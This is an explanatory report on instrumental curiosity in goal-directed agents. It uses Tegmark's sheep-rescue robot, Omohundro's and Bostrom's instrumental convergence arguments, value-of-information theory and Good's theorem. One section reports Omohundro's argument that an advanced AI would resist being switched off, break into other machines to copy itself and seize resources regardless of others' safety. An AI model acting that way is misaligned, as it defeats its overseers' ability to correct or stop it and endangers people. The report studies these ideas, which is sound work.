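# Instrumental curiosity in goal-directed agents and the rescue-the-sheep thought experiment

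## The robot, the sheep and the wolf

Instrumental curiosity is the seeking of information by an agent only because it expects the information to help it act better. In this literature, an *agent* is anything that chooses its actions for their results, such as a person, a chess program or a robot in a computer game. The idea belongs partly to decision theory, which studies how to choose under uncertainty and how much it is worth to learn something before choosing. It also belongs to the debate about advanced artificial intelligence, where writers ask what a machine with a given goal will do without being told to.

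In *Life 3.0*, a book on the future of AI, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) illustrates the idea with a game. A robot scores by bringing sheep from a pasture to a barn before a wolf eats them. A bomb, a potion and a gun are somewhere in the landscape. The robot's only goal is to save as many sheep as possible, and that goal includes nothing about the robot itself, its equipment or the terrain.

Tegmark then asks what the robot's best strategy would be. If the robot runs into the bomb, it will rescue no more sheep, so it has a reason to avoid the bomb. Its current path eventually leads to the pasture, but a shorter one exists, and arriving sooner leaves the wolf less time to eat sheep. The robot therefore also has a reason to explore. If it explores thoroughly, it learns that the potion makes it faster and that the gun lets it shoot the wolf, so it has a reason to pick up both.

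A small difference in wording between two versions of this passage matters. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, an excerpt on the website of the Future of Life Institute, writes that there "might be" a shorter path and that the robot "could discover" the potion and the gun. In the book, the shorter path exists, and the robot "will discover" what the two objects do. The cautious wording fits the robot's situation better, because the robot, unlike the book's reader, can't see the whole map. A robot that already knew about the shortcut would just take it, but this one has a reason to look around because, for all it knows, there could be one.

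### The basic terms

A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake, which for the robot is saving sheep. "Values" here means that the robot ranks outcomes by how many sheep end up in the barn, not that it feels anything. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues only because it helps with a final goal, such as avoiding the bomb. Tegmark's example in the book is eating, which serves replication because an animal that starves has no offspring.

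A *world model* is whatever an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. For the robot, a rough map, an estimate of the wolf's speed and the knowledge that bombs explode could be enough. World models can be incomplete or wrong, and agents can improve them by exploring. When the robot finds the shortcut, its predictions improve and it can pick a better route, even though it can't move any faster.

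*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it. Alexei may act to gain information, but only to rule out some of the games he could be playing. The sheep robot is uncertain in the same way, since a world with a path behind the trees and a world without one look the same from where it stands. The comparison doesn't extend to the bomb, because nothing in the game can destroy Alexei.

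A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or odds over actions, for each situation or history. Two examples are "always run the known path" and "try the turning by the trees on the first trip, and after that take whichever path was shorter". The second policy needs the history because the robot's later choice at the fork depends on what it learned on the first trip. On that first trip the robot *explores*, which means it acts to learn about the world. Later it *exploits*, which means it acts on what it already believes to be best. Many actions do some of both. For example, a run along the familiar path saves sheep and may also reveal that the wolf has moved.

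An agent with *instrumental curiosity* seeks information only because it expects the information to improve its later actions. With *intrinsic curiosity*, the agent values novelty or learning for its own sake, or its designers reward it for them. Robohub's *Future robots will learn through curiosity and self-generated goals* describes a project of the intrinsic kind, GOAL-Robots, which aims to build robots that explore out of curiosity and set their own goals. One of its simulated robots investigates spheres that turn on when touched. That robot has a reason to touch a sphere just because it has not done so before. Tegmark's robot would touch one only if it thought the sphere might be relevant to the sheep. An onlooker might not be able to tell the two robots apart for the first few minutes, but Tegmark's robot would leave the spheres alone once it had ruled out any connection to the sheep.

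### Pulling the three subgoals apart

Tegmark derives self-preservation, exploration and resource acquisition in a single paragraph, but exploration, unlike the other two, depends on the robot not knowing something that matters to its score. Suppose the robot starts with a complete and accurate map that labels every object with its effects. It still has a reason to avoid the bomb, and to fetch the potion and the gun if they save more sheep than the detour loses, but it has no reason to explore.

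In Tegmark's version of the story, acquiring resources also depends on curiosity. The robot has a reason to want a gun only after it explores, finds one, and learns that it can be used against wolves. This is why exploration can be hazardous to others, since whoever specified the goal may never have thought about guns. The dependence is specific to this game, because a robot that started with a list of useful objects could go straight to collecting them. The value of exploring also depends on survival, since a robot destroyed by the bomb cannot use its map.

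The subgoals also differ in whether they stay useful when the final goal changes. A second robot in the same landscape might have the sole goal of picking as many flowers in the pasture as it can before dark. It would have much the same reason as the first robot to look for a shorter path, and the potion would help it just as much, but the gun would be useless to it unless the wolf also attacks robots. This interests writers on AI because someone who knew nothing about either robot's final goal could still guess that both might look for a shortcut.

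### Where the argument comes from

Tegmark credits that kind of guess to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, posted online in November 2007 and printed the following February, Omohundro (2007) identifies several "drives" in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. In the printed version, Omohundro (2008) argues that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone else's safety. The robot would do these things, which are not part of chess, because it can't win games while switched off and can win more of them with more computing power.

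This account does not list curiosity about the outside world as a separate drive. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the essay, describes a strong drive in such systems to model themselves, because a machine should understand its own software before rewriting it. The talk also mentions faster learning within a system's domain as one of several upgrades. A later text on the same website, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), comes closer to including such curiosity. In its example, the chess robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. These are sources of information, but the text discusses them under resource acquisition. In the sheep game the order is reversed, and the robot learns before it acquires resources.

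The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the idea explicitly as the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these would raise their chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. The five he discusses are self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He includes information under cognitive enhancement, arguing that agents will tend to value both better reasoning and many kinds of information because both lead to better decisions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) shortens the list to self-improvement, preservation of self and goals, and resource acquisition, and also has no separate entry for gathering information.

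Tegmark explained the incentive for curiosity three years before his book introduced the robot and the sheep. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) divides an AI's incentives into capability enhancement and goal retention, and divides capability enhancement into better hardware, better software and a "better world model". The incentive to improve the world model favours gathering more information about the world and how it works. Much of the paper then concerns the risk that a better world model may undermine the goals it was supposed to serve. Self-preservation and resource acquisition both fall under hardware, since destruction is the worst thing that can happen to hardware. The incentives to avoid the bomb and to find the shortcut, which appear together in the game, therefore come from separate branches of the argument. The book adds the example of a girl who wants to become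 the world's best tennis player. She trains her muscles and technique, and also builds a mental model that helps her predict what her opponents will do.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

Tegmark uses the sheep game to answer the objection that talk of machines defending themselves and piling up resources seems to project human, "alpha-male" traits onto them. According to this objection, competition during evolution produced those traits in animals, but people design AI systems and so could make them unambitious and self-sacrificing.

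He doesn't attribute the objection to anyone, but the phrase has a recent history. In Edge's collection of short answers by scientists and other writers, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He repeats the criticism in a later essay, adding that the megalomaniac despots in history are products of a particular past.

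Tegmark replies that the robot's goal is purely altruistic, yet the subgoals appear anyway. They don't require an evolutionary history, only a goal and a landscape in which staying intact, knowing the way and being well equipped all help. This answers the claim that such subgoals can arise *only* in evolved creatures, if one grants that the robot plans at all. It is a weaker answer to the milder objection that designers who don't want these subgoals can build machines without them. Omohundro partly concedes that objection by defining drives, in a passage Bostrom quotes, as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The sheep game does show that a machine can act in its own interest even when its final goal includes no self-interest.

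Bostrom is wary of anthropomorphism, and he dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent might resist through willpower. Many people with very different aims fill in their tax returns, he points out, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. The word "curiosity" can mislead in the same way. In people, curiosity comes with a desire to know and some pleasure in finding out, but the argument about the robot depends on neither. Bostrom lists scientific curiosity among the traits that a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, might entirely lack as a final value. Such a machine could still investigate the world very thoroughly for the sake of something else.

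Pinker objects mostly to the idea that machines would want to depose their masters. Even if he were right, the case for exploration could still hold, because a robot can have a reason to look behind the trees without having any reason to take control of the farm.

### What a story of this kind can show

The sheep game shows that an agent can have a reason to seek knowledge even when its final goal does not mention knowledge. This one example is enough to refute the view that a machine will explore only if its makers give it a desire to explore. The robot's reason for exploring does not depend on the shortcut being real. If it has good grounds to think a shorter path is likely, searching is sensible even if it finds no shortcut.

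The story doesn't include enough detail to determine how strong the robot's reason to explore is. Tegmark's text doesn't give the distances, the wolf's speed, or how many sheep would be lost to a wasted detour. If the wolf is already in the pasture and only one sheep is left, the robot should probably take the path it knows. Bostrom lists several conditions under which an agent may do without more knowledge, such as when it has reliable expert advice or when the knowledge would take too much time and effort to acquire and store. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. In the game, a trustworthy shepherd with a map would similarly reduce the robot's reason to explore the landscape.

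The story also can't show that an actual machine would act on the reason to explore. Tegmark's broad use of the word "goal" can mislead on this point. Earlier in the same chapter, he compares a lifeguard, who runs along the beach before she swims because running is faster, with a ray of light, which also minimizes its travel time by bending as it enters water. But light does not look for quicker routes, because it does not choose its route by predicting where the alternatives lead. The argument for curiosity requires an agent that does choose this way, and that predicts what it might learn as well as where it might end up. A game robot with a fixed script ("go to the pasture, pick up a sheep, go to the barn") could keep bringing in sheep without ever leaving the path, even if a shortcut would raise its score.

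Omohundro and Bostrom both allow for this gap between having an incentive and acting on it. Omohundro makes his claim about "sufficiently powerful" systems, and Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognize their instrumental reasons. Tegmark goes rather quickly from the incentive to the behavior. He supposes that the robot explores thoroughly, and concludes that it "developed" its subgoals from the single goal of saving sheep. Whether a particular robot with the incentive to explore does so depends on how its makers built or trained it.

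## What a piece of information is worth to a planner

Assigning numbers to the game makes it possible to calculate whether the sheep robot should look around before it runs. This report adds the numbers below to Tegmark's example and uses round ones to keep the arithmetic short.

Twenty sheep stand in the pasture, and the wolf eats one a minute until the robot arrives, after which the rest are safe. The path the robot knows takes 10 minutes, so it saves 10 sheep. Another path forks off at the start. The robot thinks that with probability 0.3 this path is a shortcut, which would reach the pasture in 4 minutes and save 16 sheep. Otherwise it is a dead end, and the robot would have to turn back and use the known path, arriving after 16 minutes and saving 4. The robot could find out which it is by climbing a rise beside the fork, but that takes a minute, during which the wolf eats another sheep.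 The robot makes the trip only once (if it made more trips, a single look could help on many of them).

| Plan | If the fork is a shortcut (0.3) | If it is a dead end (0.7) | Expected sheep saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the known path | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the fork without looking | 16 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Look first, then choose | 15 | 9 | 10.8 |

The *expected* number of sheep is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the fork without looking gives an expected 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 4 = 7.6 sheep. A robot that looks first takes the fork if it sees a shortcut and the known path if it doesn't. Looking delays it by a minute either way, so its expected number is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 9 = 10.8.

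So a robot that cares only about saving sheep should spend its first minute gathering information, even though this saves no sheep directly. Seven times in ten, it will then take the path it would have taken anyway and lose one sheep to the delay. The other three times, it will save five more sheep than it otherwise would have.

### The definition

The *value of information* is how much an agent's expected result improves if it can observe something before it chooses. To compute it, take the expected result of choosing the best act after the observation, and subtract the expected result of the best act without it:

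$$V = \sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e_k)\;-\;\max_a EU(a)$$

Here $e_k$ is a possible finding, $P(e_k)$ is its probability, and $EU(a \mid e_k)$ is the expected utility of act $a$ once the agent knows the finding. *Utility* is a number for how good a result is to the agent, which for the robot is the number of sheep saved. If looking took no time, the first term would be 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.8, and the second term, from the known path, is 10. The information is therefore worth 1.8 sheep. Since each minute of delay loses one sheep, the robot should be willing to spend up to 1.8 minutes getting it.

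The engineer Ronald Howard gave the idea this form in *Information Value Theory*, a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He was unhappy with attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of communication to decisions. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information. In the sheep game, the robot should not spend even a second finding out whether the barn door is red or green. Yet at even odds the door's color carries one bit on Shannon's measure, more than the 0.88 bits in the question about the fork.

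Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost in advance would add only 1/96 to that, while knowing the lowest rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide, but knowing that bid is much more useful because the company could then tell which bids would win the contract.

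Howard calls perfect knowledge of an uncertain quantity "clairvoyance". Nobody can buy it, but its value is the most any real test of that quantity could be worth. In the bidding example, the company should turn down any cost accountant who charges more than 1/96.

### When a look pays

Let $p$ be the probability that the fork is a shortcut. The known path saves 10 sheep, taking the fork blind saves $4 + 12p$ on average, and looking first saves $9 + 6p$. Looking beats the known path when $9 + 6p > 10$, or $p > 1/6$. It beats taking the fork blind when $9 + 6p > 4 + 12p$, or $p < 5/6$. The robot should therefore look when $p$ is between 1/6 and 5/6. Outside that range, it is already confident enough that looking isn't worth the minute it takes.

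The look is worth most at *p* = 1/2, where it would save three extra sheep if it took no time, because the known path and the blind fork are equally good there. The robot is also most uncertain at 1/2, but that is a coincidence of the numbers. If the dead end delayed the robot by only two minutes instead of six, the two plans would tie at *p* = 1/4, and the look would be worth most there. Information is worth most to an agent when its options look equally good, even if it is fairly sure of the facts.

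So far the look has been perfect. Suppose now that mist hangs over the fork and the robot judges correctly only 80 percent of the time, whichever kind of fork it is. It will think it sees a shortcut with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. When it does, the chance that there really is one rises to 0.24/0.38, or about 63 percent, which is enough to make the fork the better choice. The possible results, after paying for the look, are then:

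- a real shortcut that the robot recognizes, with probability 0.24, which saves 15;
- a dead end that it mistakes for a shortcut, with probability 0.14, which saves 3;
- no sign of a shortcut, with probability 0.62, which sends it down the known path and saves 9.

The average is 3.6 + 0.42 + 5.58 = 9.6 sheep, less than the 10 that the robot gets by setting off at once. The misty look would raise the average by 0.6 of a sheep if it took no time, but the minute it takes lowers the average by one sheep. The look would have to be right about 87 percent of the time to make up for that minute.

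An even less accurate look can be worth nothing. If the robot is right 65 percent of the time, seeing an apparent shortcut raises the probability of a real one only to about 44 percent, so the robot should take the known path whatever it sees. If two such looks have independent errors and both suggest a shortcut, the probability rises to about 60 percent, and the robot should take the fork. Together, the two looks are worth about a quarter of a sheep. Howard found a milder case in the bidding problem, where knowing both quantities adds 29/96 to the expected profit, while their separate values add up to only 28/96. An agent that evaluates questions one at a time can therefore miss a set worth asking.

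What the robot loses by looking may also vary with the state of the world. If climbing the rise carried a small chance of setting off the bomb and losing every sheep, the perfect look would no longer be worthwhile once that chance reached about 7 percent. Thinking also takes time, and another chapter in Howard and Matheson's collection extends the calculation to the value of further analysis and computation. If the robot takes two minutes to decide whether to look for one minute, it has already lost more than the look could gain.

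### Good's theorem

In all these cases, looking was worth zero or more before subtracting whatever the agent gave up to look. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note in 1967 that this holds in general for a certain kind of agent. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a horse called Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse wins is one number given only that the champion jockey is riding, and another given everything else a bettor knows. Ayer's puzzle was why anyone should prefer to bet on the second number if, as one view of probability holds, both are correct relative to their evidence.

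Good answered that the bettor can expect to do better with it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its forerunners. In slightly different notation, the proof is as follows.

1. Let $h_i$ be the hypotheses about the world and $u(a,h_i)$ the utility of act $a$ if $h_i$ is true. Without observing anything, the agent expects $EU(a)=\sum_i P(h_i)\,u(a,h_i)$ from each act. Call the best one $a^*$.
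2. After a finding $e_k$, the agent replaces $P(h_i)$ with $P(h_i \mid e_k)$, as Bayes' rule requires, and each act's expected utility becomes $EU(a \mid e_k)=\sum_i P(h_i \mid e_k)\,u(a,h_i)$.
3. Exactly one of the findings will occur, so $P(h_i)=\sum_k P(e_k)\,P(h_i \mid e_k)$. It follows that $EU(a)=\sum_k P(e_k)\,EU(a \mid e_k)$. The agent's present estimate of an act is the average of its possible later estimates.
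4. Whatever the finding, the best act in the light of it is at least as good as $a^*$, because $a^*$ is still available: $\max_a EU(a \mid e_k)\ge EU(a^* \mid e_k)$.
5. Weighting both sides by $P(e_k)$ and adding up gives

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e_k)\;\ge\;\sum_k P(e_k)\,EU(a^* \mid e_k)=EU(a^*)$$

The left side is the expected utility of observing and then choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing at once. We can check step 3 with the 80 percent look. Before looking, the robot expects 7.6 sheep from the fork. After a free look, it would expect about 11.6 with probability 0.38 and about 5.2 with probability 0.62, which still averages 7.6. The robot gains from looking because it can then avoid the fork in the second case.

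The inequality is strict if some finding with positive probability would make $a^*$ no longer one of the best acts. Torsell puts the condition a little too strongly, saying that free evidence has positive value unless the set of best acts is the same for every finding. A look that is right exactly 70 percent of the time is a counterexample. If it indicates a shortcut, the fork and the known path are equally good, and if it doesn't, the known path is the only best act. The set of best acts changes with the finding, but the look is worth nothing because the known path is always among them.

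In 1931, before Good, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published essentially the same argument. She asked why, if we know how often marked cards are court cards, we prefer to judge a face-down card by the mark on its back rather than by the make-up of the whole pack. Frank Ramsey had proved the result even earlier, in a note published long after his death as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

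Good's theorem needs a proof because true evidence doesn't always lead to better choices. Pettigrew (2024) gives a small example in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. Staying indoors is worth 8 to you. Going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it rains. You think the three are equally likely, so going out is worth 7 on average and you stay in. Then you learn that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so you go, but it turns out to be windy and you end up 2 worse off than if you had stayed in. The theorem allows for such cases because it is only about what an agent should expect, which is that the helpful findings will outweigh the misleading ones.

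### The assumptions

The proof makes several assumptions about the agent. The agent has a single probability for each hypothesis and each finding, and these obey the rules of probability. It prefers whichever act has the highest expected utility. It will update by Bayes' rule on whatever it finds and then choose the best act, and it is sure beforehand that it will do both.

Other assumptions concern the observation. It takes no time, money or other resources. Exactly one of the possible findings is true in any state of the world, and the agent learns which one. After observing, the agent has the same acts available, and each is worth as much in each state of the world as before. The observation doesn't alter the facts or anyone else's behavior. Finally, the agent knows what choice it is going to face. Pettigrew shows that this last assumption can be dropped, as long as the agent also updates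 on which choice it faces once that becomes clear.

An agent that misreads its evidence can do worse by looking, even when looking uses no time or other resources. Suppose a robot completely trusts the look that is right 65 percent of the time. It will take the fork whenever it seems to see a shortcut, and will save 9.7 sheep on average instead of the 10 it would save without looking. If its designers can't correct its overconfidence, they should stop it from looking.

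The requirement that the findings don't overlap also matters. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre with equal probability. You can ask about the color and will be told "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. You can then accept a bet that pays 3 on teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before asking, you would refuse the bet, since it loses a third of a unit on average. But either answer, taken at face value, raises the probability of teal to a half, so after asking you would always accept, and would lose on average. Someone who knows how the answers are chosen can avoid this loss. They know "teal or ochre" is given only when the handkerchief is ochre, so they refuse the bet on hearing it, accept on hearing the other answer, and gain a third of a unit on average by asking. They should update on having received the answer, which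 is more informative than the answer alone.

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to agents whose observations shift their probabilities without making any finding certain, provided that they follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for such cases.

Listing every possible finding is harder for Tegmark's robot than for the one at the fork. Tegmark has his robot discover a potion and a gun, but a robot that has never heard of potions can't assign a probability to finding one. It can make a cruder estimate, for example by using how often unfamiliar objects proved useful in earlier games as the probability of finding "something useful". If Anyone Builds It's *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* refers to estimates of this sort when it argues that a calculation could replace a curiosity drive.

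### Agents that would rather not look

The assumption that agents maximize expected utility is more controversial, because many people give extra weight to bad results and don't think this is foolish. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory for such agents. It starts from the worst possible result and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a weight smaller than the probability of getting at least that much, such as the square of that probability.

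A robot with this cautious attitude would turn down a free look that is right 90 percent of the time. If it looks and acts on what it sees, it will save 16 sheep with probability 0.27, 10 with probability 0.66 and 4 with probability 0.07. The expected number is 11.2, compared with 10 from the known path. But the cautious rule scores this prospect at 4 + 6 × 0.93² + 6 × 0.27², or about 9.6, which is less than 10. The robot also can't plan to look and then keep to the known path whatever it sees, because it knows in advance that it would take the fork if it saw an apparent shortcut. The chance of a real shortcut would then be 79 percent, and the fork would score about 11.6 even on the cautious rule.

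Buchak's paper *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) argues that looking for more evidence is sometimes not instrumentally rational, because the gains from good evidence do not make up for the risk of misleading evidence. Avoiding evidence might still be a fault in someone whose goal is to have accurate beliefs rather than to save sheep. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that it may not be, and that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable from the standpoint of having accurate beliefs. A defender of Good can instead count the refusal of a free, 90 percent reliable look as evidence against the cautious rule.

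Pettigrew traces these failures to the *sure-thing principle*, which holds that if you would prefer one option to another whether you learned that something is true or that it is false, you should prefer it before you learn which. Expected utility obeys this principle, but some common preferences violate it. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people would rather have a certain million pounds than an 89 percent chance of a million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing, yet would rather have a 10 percent chance of five million than an 11 percent chance of one million. If each option is a lottery with 100 tickets, the two options in each choice pay the same on 89 of the tickets. On the other 11, the second choice is identical to the first. So in one of the two choices, someone with these preferences must be better off, by their own standard,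 not knowing whether their ticket is among the 89.

Agents without definite probabilities can have a similar problem. Suppose the robot knows that the fork is a shortcut with probability 0.6, so taking it saves 11.2 sheep on average. A sign beside the fork is either truthful or the reverse of the truth, and the robot knows only that the chance of its being truthful is between 10 and 90 percent. Before reading the sign, the robot would take the fork. Afterwards, whatever is written on it, the probability of a shortcut could be anything from about 14 to about 93 percent, depending on how likely the sign is to be truthful. If the robot follows a rule called Γ-maximin, choosing the option whose lowest possible expected value is highest, it then takes the known path and saves 10. It would do better not to read the sign, and would give up as many as 1.2 sheep to avoid reading it.

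A robot that gave the sign a 50 percent chance of being truthful would read it and still take the fork. Another reply keeps the vague probabilities and also works for the risk-averse robot. Both robots lose by looking only because they will choose again afterwards. If they could commit beforehand to what they would do after each possible finding, looking could not hurt them, because one available plan would be to take the fork whatever is on the sign. But the robot would sometimes have to carry out a plan it no longer likes, and whether a rational agent would do that is disputed.

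### Being seen to know

Good's proof also fails when having the information changes the situation. Suppose the farmer owns a dog that can save three sheep, and he sends it out only if the robot hasn't looked at the fork. A robot that doesn't look takes the known path, and 13 sheep survive. If it takes a free look, it gets no help and saves 11.8 on average.

The philosopher Schwarz gives purer cases of this kind in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. In one, you can take either a black box or a white box. A psychologist has predicted which you would pick if you had no evidence, and has put a dollar in that one. Someone offers you a note naming the box with the dollar, and you are 90 percent sure the note is correct. If you don't read it, you pick the box the psychologist predicted and get the dollar, but if you do read it, you follow the note and have only a 90 percent chance of getting it.

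In another of his cases, which involves no opponent, you are about to choose between a crime novel and a biography, and you would enjoy the novel more. If you first read a summary that names the murderer, it will spoil the novel and you will take the biography.

One reply is that these cases don't count against the theorem, because each breaks one of its assumptions. A spoiled novel is not the same option as an unspoiled one, and the loss of the farmer's dog is a harm caused by looking. Schwarz grants part of this but thinks that the proof leaves too much unsaid. When someone spoils a novel for you, you learn who did it and also that you now know who did it, and only the second fact makes the novel worse to read. When he rebuilds the argument for cases where acts can affect the world, he needs two extra conditions. Roughly, the chances of the various findings must not depend on what you choose,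 and an act must be as likely to bring you a given amount of utility after you learn a fact as when the fact is true and you haven't learned it. The farmer's dog breaks the second condition. A planner can usually assume that both conditions hold in a landscape where no one is watching, but not when it deals with people or other planners.

### Goals that give no reason to learn

Bostrom includes several of these exceptions in his claim that agents will tend to value information. In a footnote, he gives the same definition as Howard and points out that information has zero value to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions. He adds that the formal model assumes that knowledge has no value for its own sake and that other agents can't see inside the agent making the choice, and that such assumptions often fail in the real world. An agent might have a final goal that includes not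 knowing certain things, or might need to stay ignorant to keep a commitment or satisfy someone else.

He applies the same reasoning to consistency. If someone's probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer them bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker has little reason to find every inconsistency in its beliefs, and it may save effort by leaving them alone.

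Whether the robot has a reason to look depends on its goal, even in the same landscape. If it only wants to save at least 10 sheep and doesn't care about any more, the known path is certain to succeed. Even a look that takes no time is then worth nothing, and one that takes a minute would ruin the plan if the fork is a dead end. If the target is 12, the known path is sure to fail and the fork succeeds with probability 0.3, so the robot should take the fork without looking. A look that takes no time would again be worth nothing, because no finding would change what the robot does, even though it is just as unsure about the fork as a robot that wants to save as many sheep as possible.

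Robots with modest targets can still be curious. These two have nothing to learn only because the example makes them certain about everything except the fork. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before. But if checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, even a tiny chance of finding and correcting a mistake is a reason to continue. The robot that has to save 10 sheep could also have a reason to keep checking after the gate is shut, if it isn't quite sure it counted them correctly and there are still sheep outside to fetch.

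## Planning ahead when the map is unknown

The robot at the fork made a single trip, so it could use what it learned only once. Now suppose it plays many rounds in the same landscape, with twenty new sheep in the pasture each time, and trees have grown over the rise, so it can find out where the fork leads only by taking it. On a single trip, the robot should take the known path, which saves 10 sheep, because the fork saves only 7.6 on average. Over many rounds, what it learns by taking the fork once may save more sheep later than that trip loses. To work out whether it will, the robot has to predict what it will know later and what it will do with that knowledge.

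### Beliefs as part of the state

A *Markov decision process* is the usual mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. In the sheep game, a state could be the positions of the robot, the wolf and the sheep, and the reward is the number of sheep saved.

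The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. At γ = 0.9, ten sheep in the next round are worth nine in this one. An agent's *horizon* is how far into the future results affect its choices. A low discount factor makes the horizon short, and so does a game that ends after a few rounds.

An agent that knows all of these quantities can find its best policy with an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

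$$V(s)=\max_a\Bigl[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

$V(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onward, with later rewards discounted. $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$.

The robot can't use this equation directly, because it doesn't know where the fork leads and so doesn't know $P$. It can instead treat its beliefs as part of the state. A *belief state* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to the ways the world might be. Two robots at the same fork are in different states if one has already run into the dead end and the other has never tried it. Neither was given the map, but each can use Bayes' rule to work out how its beliefs would change after anything it might see.

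Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, trace the approach to work by Bellman and Robert Kalaba in 1959. Soon afterwards, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied the same problem in machines that control a process they have no complete model of. He called it *dual control*, because each control signal both steers the process and tests how it responds. The version now common in reinforcement learning, the field that studies how agents can learn from rewards which actions to take, is the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, which *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits to Michael Duff's work of 2002. With $b$ for the belief state, its Bellman equation is

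$$V(s,b)=\max_a\sum_{s',r}P(s',r\mid s,a,b)\,\bigl[\,r+\gamma V(s',b')\,\bigr]$$

Here $P(s',r\mid s,a,b)$ is the probability of getting reward $r$ and moving to state $s'$, averaged over the worlds the agent thinks possible. After seeing that result, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief state from $b$ to $b'$.

This equation adds up only rewards, which for the robot are sheep, and has no term for curiosity. Information matters only through $b'$, because an agent with better beliefs can choose better actions later and so collect more reward. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes the best policy as choosing actions both for their reward and for the information they provide, which the agent can use to get more reward.

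Good's theorem applies in this setting, so the agent never expects to lose by making an observation that takes no time and changes nothing in the world. Real exploration usually takes time and changes things, and the equation subtracts the resulting losses in the same units.

Some researchers do add a term for curiosity. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) study agents that get an extra reward for information about how their environment works. They point out that such rewards change the original problem and can lead the agent away from the best policy for its task if they don't fade as it learns. The Bayes-adaptive planner doesn't have this difficulty because its only reward is for the task.

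### The repeated sheep game

Suppose the robot has $n$ rounds left. It could save $16n$ sheep if it knew the fork was a shortcut, or $10n$ if it knew the fork was a dead end. While it is unsure, it can take either path. Taking the known path saves 10 sheep and leaves the robot just as unsure, with one fewer round left. Taking the fork saves 7.6 sheep on average and reveals whether it is a shortcut, after which the robot will average 11.8 sheep a round, the same as on a single trip with a free look.

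The robot can compare the options by starting from the last round and working backwards. Both columns of the table are for a robot that makes the best choices in all later rounds.

| Rounds left | Known path now | Fork now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 31.2 |
| 4 | 41.2 | 43 |
| 10 | 112 | 113.8 |

The first try loses 2.4 sheep on average but gains 1.8 in each later round. Those 1.8 sheep are what perfect information about the fork was worth on a single trip, and the robot now benefits from it repeatedly. With two rounds left, the total gain is smaller than the loss, but with three it is larger by 1.2 sheep. With four or more rounds left, delaying the experiment by one round loses 1.8 sheep, so the robot should try the fork straight away.

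If the rounds never end but the robot discounts each one by a factor of γ relative to the one before, the later gains are worth 1.8(γ + γ² + γ³ + …), or 1.8γ/(1 − γ). This is more than 2.4 when γ is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57.

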